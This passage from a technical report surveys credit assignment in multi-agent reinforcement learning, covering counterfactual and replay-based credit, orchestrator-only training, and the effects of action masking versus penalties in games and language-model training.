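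*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based reward for each agent with a shared reward for the team's accuracy and a reward for using tools well. The shared reward still contains noise from teammates.

Per-agent credit removes the noise from teammates, but it also fails to distinguish an agent's useful actions from its irrelevant ones. An agent that only hops has a Shapley value of zero. If it hops and scores goals, its value is positive, and a training method that applies this value to everything the agent did will reinforce the hopping along with the shots.

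In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) work out each agent's credit by comparing the team's result with the result without that agent. They tested this on pairs in which one agent thinks about a maths problem and the other solves it. Separate credit often helped, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

When one agent is removed, the remaining agent may do badly simply because it receives an empty message where it expected a plan. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Trace Is the State* that this can add to the credit an offset that further runs don't reduce. The offset is the same for every message the missing agent might have written, so it doesn't change their ranking. But if it makes all the credit too high, it acts like a baseline that is too low, and the agent reinforces whatever it happened to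 write.

Chen and colleagues avoid this with C3, the replay method described earlier, which replaces a message instead of deleting it. The agent writes several alternatives, and each one's credit is its average result minus the average for the others. The estimate is unbiased as long as the record of the conversation contains everything that could influence what happens next. A conversation that depends on a changing website, for example, would not meet this condition.

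Replaying messages also let the researchers check how accurate a learned critic is. On a two-agent maths team, they replayed each alternative message 16 times to produce a reference ranking. C3 with four replays per message reached a rank correlation of 0.69 with that reference. A critic trained on the same replays reached 0.29, and giving it up to four times as much data did not close the gap. This is the most direct evidence in this report of how unreliable a critic's credit can be.

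They then trained the two-agent team with three ways of assigning credit. Two of these were MAPPO, which used a critic, and MAGRPO, which gave both agents the same score for the whole attempt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three of the four test sets, averaged over five training runs.

| Test set | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
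| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

C3 used no more computation than the other methods, because its replays reuse the earlier part of the conversation. It produced 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for the others. Its large gain on MATH500 was measured with answers limited to 512 tokens. In a second comparison, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and only one training run per method, C3 raised the average score on four test sets by 2.26 points and MAPPO raised it by 1.17.

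The results are less encouraging for longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the replays of each message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise depends on the number of replays and how much their results vary, not directly on the number of agents. The main change was a weaker signal, since the first agent's wording hardly affected the final answer in the longest chain.

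The first message in that chain is therefore close to an irrelevant action, yet C3 gave it nonzero credit. The true differences between messages had a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the error from four replays was about 0.22. Making the error as small as the differences would take roughly 65 replays per message. The later agents write new messages in every replay, which adds their randomness to the first message's credit. In the hopping game, replacing one action leaves the teammates' contributions unchanged, so they cancel out.

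Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 avoids much of the problem by training only the orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. The subagents' parameters stay fixed, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives ambiguous credit and unstable training as the reasons for this design. Credit is ambiguous because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their jobs.

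On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 72.8 percent for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. It can use up to 100 subagents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field. These figures show that the design works, but not that it would have failed if the subagents had also been trained. Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in their organisations on one shared advantage and still saw improvement.

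Because the subagents are fixed, only the orchestrator can learn new superstitions. Early in training it receives a small bonus for creating subagents, so that it doesn't just do everything itself. A second bonus, for subtasks that the subagents finish, discourages it from creating them for no reason. Both bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training.

The orchestrator also has a time limit, which counts its own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the group counts as 30, and adding a fourth that does 20 steps of useless work doesn't change that. Once the bonuses are gone, the orchestrator isn't penalised for an unnecessary subagent as long as it isn't the slowest, so a habit of creating too many could survive, like the free hop.

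## Masking useless actions and changing penalties

A designer doesn't need to estimate the contribution of some actions, because the rules of the game already determine it. A skater without the ball can't throw it. If the agent chooses to throw anyway, nothing happens, but the team's next reward or penalty still changes how likely the agent is to make that choice again. An impossible action is therefore much like the free hop, except that it wastes a decision. Agents have many chances to make this mistake, because with one ball and six players, at least five can't throw at any moment.

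### How a mask works

Action masking stops an agent from choosing impossible actions. The policy network gives each action a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Before that step, the mask replaces the logit of every impossible action with a large negative number, such as −100 million, so its probability is effectively zero.

Suppose a skater without the ball can choose to skate, jump or throw, and all three logits are zero, so each action has probability 1/3. The team then scores, giving an advantage of 2. The chosen action's logit rises by 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/3, and each of the other two falls by 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

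| | Skate | Jump | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Update if the agent chose to throw | −0.67 | −0.67 | +1.33 |
| Probability with a mask | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Update if the agent chose to jump | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Without the mask, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of the failed throw rises from 33.3 to 37.9 percent. With the mask, the agent can't choose the throw, and the throw's logit doesn't change. The jump still gets credit for the goal, whether or not it helped.

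Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this update is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The software must use the masked probabilities for the update as well as for choosing actions. If the update used the unmasked ones, the jump in the example would lower the throw logit by 0.67, even though the agent could not have thrown. In their experiments, agents trained this way still scored well, but their policies changed far more between updates.

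A dead unit in a StarCraft battle is an extreme case, because it can't act but still receives the team's reward. If the mask leaves only one action, that action has a probability of 1 and a gradient of zero, so no reward can strengthen it. But the critic still has to predict the dead unit's return. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) got better results when they gave the critic a fixed input containing only the dead unit's identity than when they left the input unchanged or discarded the steps after the unit died.

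### The report from Roller Champions

Iskander and colleagues masked player actions that were still recharging or that the state of the ball or the game ruled out. They also masked directions towards targets the agent had no clear line of sight to. They call masking "imperative to overcoming superstition". Before they added masking, training was unstable, and training with penalties eventually produced agents that did nothing.

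This is more informative than their remark about batch size because it describes what went wrong without the remedy. But they don't report scores or the number of runs for the comparison, or give an example of a superstition that the mask removed. Doing nothing is also more like the behaviour of a lazy agent than a ritual. Better measurements come from other games, mostly with a single agent.

### Masks compared with penalties

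Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent selects a unit by choosing a square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can use. A random choice is valid 12.5 percent of the time on the smallest map and 0.35 percent on the largest. Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with applying a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each one. The table shows average returns over four training runs.

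| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, the main problem was probably exploration, since agents without a mask rarely gave a valid command. On the smallest map, the agents failed differently. With a penalty of 1, they found their first reward within 1 percent of the training time, but they learned to avoid the penalty without learning to harvest, and finished with a return of zero and no invalid choices of unit.

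In theory, a mask is equivalent to an infinite penalty. *VAM* (2026), which applies masks to a language model that plays chess, points out that the best policy never takes a forbidden action in either case. The μRTS results show that masks and penalties can have different effects during training, when a large penalty can discourage the agent from trying anything.

Agents in μRTS may have learned a useless habit. On the 10 × 10 map with no penalty, they tried to command units that weren't theirs an average of about 103 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. Only a handful of the 100 squares held such a unit, so random choices would have produced far fewer attempts. The average is consistent with two of the four runs making this mistake at nearly every step. Reward was so rare in these runs that the habit may not have come from coincidence with reward. This version of PPO rescales advantages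 to a standard size, so errors in the predicted return can change the policy even when the agent receives no reward.

A test in a simulated computer network comes closer to isolating false credit. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the software replaced each invalid action with a random valid one without telling the agent, so the agent could receive credit for a success that its chosen action had not caused. It scored 283 this way and 359 when the software gave no reward for replaced actions. With a penalty of 1 for each invalid choice, it scored 0, and the paper describes it as paralysed. The paper gives only one score for each condition, so the gap between 283 and 359 could be partly luck.

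### How useful actions disappear

Masks also prevent a problem that larger batches can't fix. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studied Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One action, descending, works only on a staircase. Everywhere else it wastes a turn, so training rightly makes the agent less likely to choose it there. But the network shares many parameters across situations, so the agent also becomes less likely to descend on staircases, which it has hardly visited yet.

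Without a mask, training systematically pushed the probability of descending while on a staircase down from 2.3 percent to below 0.01 percent within 50 million frames. The probability stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million frames.

The agents largely recovered in the end. With the strongest network, the final return was 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it. On a simpler version of the game, the masked agents did slightly worse (18.9 against 19.2). The benefit also depends on how much the mask covers. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) suggests that masks matter less in some StarCraft research because the masks there cover the type of action but not its details, such as the target.

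Masked agents can become dependent on the mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed it after training in Craftax, the return fell to −0.9 with all three network designs they tried, because the agents had never needed to learn which actions were possible. Training the network to also predict which actions were possible, and using its predictions as the mask, restored the return to 43.2. Dependence on the mask is rarely a concern in a video game like Roller Champions, because the game can supply the mask whenever the agents play.

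### Why the skaters may have stopped acting

Iskander and colleagues don't explain why penalties led to inaction. The following explanation is an inference from their rules and the experiments above.

The nine player actions don't include waiting. Apart from braking, the easiest way to do nothing may have been to choose an impossible action. Throwing and passing are impossible most of the time, so training could have suppressed them even when a player has the ball, as it suppressed descending in Craftax.

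Penalties would have made this harder to escape. A one-point goal gives the scoring team 2 and costs the other team 2*m*, where *m* is the penalty multiplier. If both teams are equally likely to score, the average reward per team is:

$$\frac{2 - 2m}{2} = 1 - m$$

Without penalties, a goal is worth 1 on average to each team, so both benefit from active play. With full penalties, it is worth nothing on average, the same as an episode in which nobody scores. A team can still gain by outplaying its opponents, but unskilled agents have to detect that gain amid the noise from five other players. If both teams become inactive, the rewards stop and the advantages approach zero, which leaves little to get the agents moving again. A mask would help by forcing them to take actions that have an effect, which keeps the ball moving and produces rewards to learn from.

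Iskander and colleagues found that when they used no penalties, self-play helped prevent the two opposing teams from collaborating. This fits the account here, because it suggests that both sides gained from goals at either end. Recording how often agents choose impossible actions during training, with and without penalties, would be a better test.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar collapse in language models. The models earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer. The training set mixed easy and hard questions so that answering all of them would lose points on average.

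Penalties for wrong answers to hard questions made the smaller model stop answering easy ones. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. It was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time when forced to answer. When the hard questions gave no reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000.

The average reward rose towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve looked like progress. By the end, the reward gradient had vanished. According to the analysis, an entropy bonus doesn't prevent this, because its effect weakens along with the gradient as the model becomes certain to decline. In a single run, a larger model was stuck for about 6,000 updates before it recovered.

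The comparison with Roller Champions is imperfect because answering everything lost points, whereas active play between evenly matched teams breaks even under full penalties. Something else would have had to push the skaters towards inaction, such as the suppression of useful actions or noise.

### What the penalty multiplier changes

Iskander and colleagues also varied the multiplier to produce opponents of different difficulty. The last column of the table illustrates why play might change, using a simple case in which a team can score one point for certain or try for three, and the other team scores one point if the attempt fails. Each figure is the chance of success at which trying for three becomes worthwhile.

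| Penalty | Resulting play | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Cautious and defensive, with no attempts at multi-point goals | 50 percent |
| Half | Frequent attempts at multi-point goals, with sophisticated defence | 43 percent |
| None | Quick to learn multi-point goals, slower to learn defence | 33 percent |

Changing the multiplier changes the objective, and so what counts as good play, whereas a larger batch estimates the same objective more precisely. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) changed only the rewards in the video game Pong and turned two competing players into partners that kept the ball in play for as long as possible.

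A lower penalty doesn't necessarily make learning less noisy either. Consider episodes that always end in a one-point goal, and let *W* be 1 if the agent's team scores it and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the small checkpoint rewards, the return is:

$$R = 2W - 2m(1 - W) = (2 + 2m)W - 2m$$

The baseline removes the constant at the end. The multiplier then scales the signal and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. Unless the software rescales the advantages, going from no penalty to a full penalty doubles the size of each update, much as doubling the learning rate would. The multiplier can affect the ratio when goals have different values or when an episode can end without a goal.

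If an odd habit disappears after a designer lowers the penalty, it may have had a purpose under the old rules. For example, some skaters defended their goal with high jumps, which are worth more when conceding a goal brings a penalty.

### Masks in Avalon-M1

Zarov and colleagues used "mask" differently when they trained their organisations of language-model agents. Their masks exclude some of the text from the update calculation but don't stop the agents from producing it.

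In several environments where rewards can be negative, they left out whole attempts that earned zero reward, to discourage inaction. Suppose that out of 16 attempts at a task, eight lose a point, four gain a point and four do nothing. The average reward is −0.25, so doing nothing is better than average. With the usual GRPO formula, everything written in the idle attempts would get an advantage of about 0.30, and the model would become more likely to do nothing. Leaving those attempts out prevents this, but it also means the model gets no direct encouragement to wait when it should, such as when no available trade is worth making.

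Che and colleagues proved that discarding groups in which every attempt earned the same reward does not change the expected push towards inaction per attempt, so doing only that would not be enough.

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested an earlier version of the idea, with mixed results. Agents learned from rare rewards with help from a second agent, and skipped the update when a batch of play contained no reward. On a task about building combat units, skipping these updates raised the average score from 2.95 to 9.48 with one training schedule but lowered it from 8.31 to 6.96 with another. Agents without a helper did not benefit.

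Zarov and colleagues also masked two kinds of faulty text:

- **Repetition:** an agent's text, if it repeated a sequence of up to 32 tokens at least 20 times and the repetition covered 300 tokens or more.
- **Misplaced commands:** turns in which a command to use a tool ended up in the agent's private reasoning.

The masks stop a successful attempt from reinforcing this text but don't directly discourage it. The researchers penalised other faults, at 0.1 per token for malformed commands and 0.05 per token for commands that caused an error. The organisations' improvement came from the whole training recipe, so we can't tell from it how much the masks or penalties contributed.

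### Actions that a mask leaves open

A rule-based mask blocks only actions known in advance to be impossible. A defender at the far end of the arena can still jump, so the mask allows it, and the jump can still receive credit for a teammate's goal. Masking also doesn't reduce the noise in that credit.

A designer could go further and mask actions that are possible but seem pointless. However, agents may find uses for these actions that the designer did not foresee. In an early version of Roller Champions, the dodge caused a sharp turn, and agents used it to switch between skating clockwise and anti-clockwise. A mask that allowed dodging only near an opponent might have prevented them from discovering this use.

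*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) builds masks from estimates of what each action causes. Such a mask could in principle block a useless jump. But in a team, separating the jump's effect from everything the other players do takes a lot of data, as it does in the replacement test. If the estimate is wrong, the mask may remove a useful action, and the agent can't correct the mistake by trying that action.
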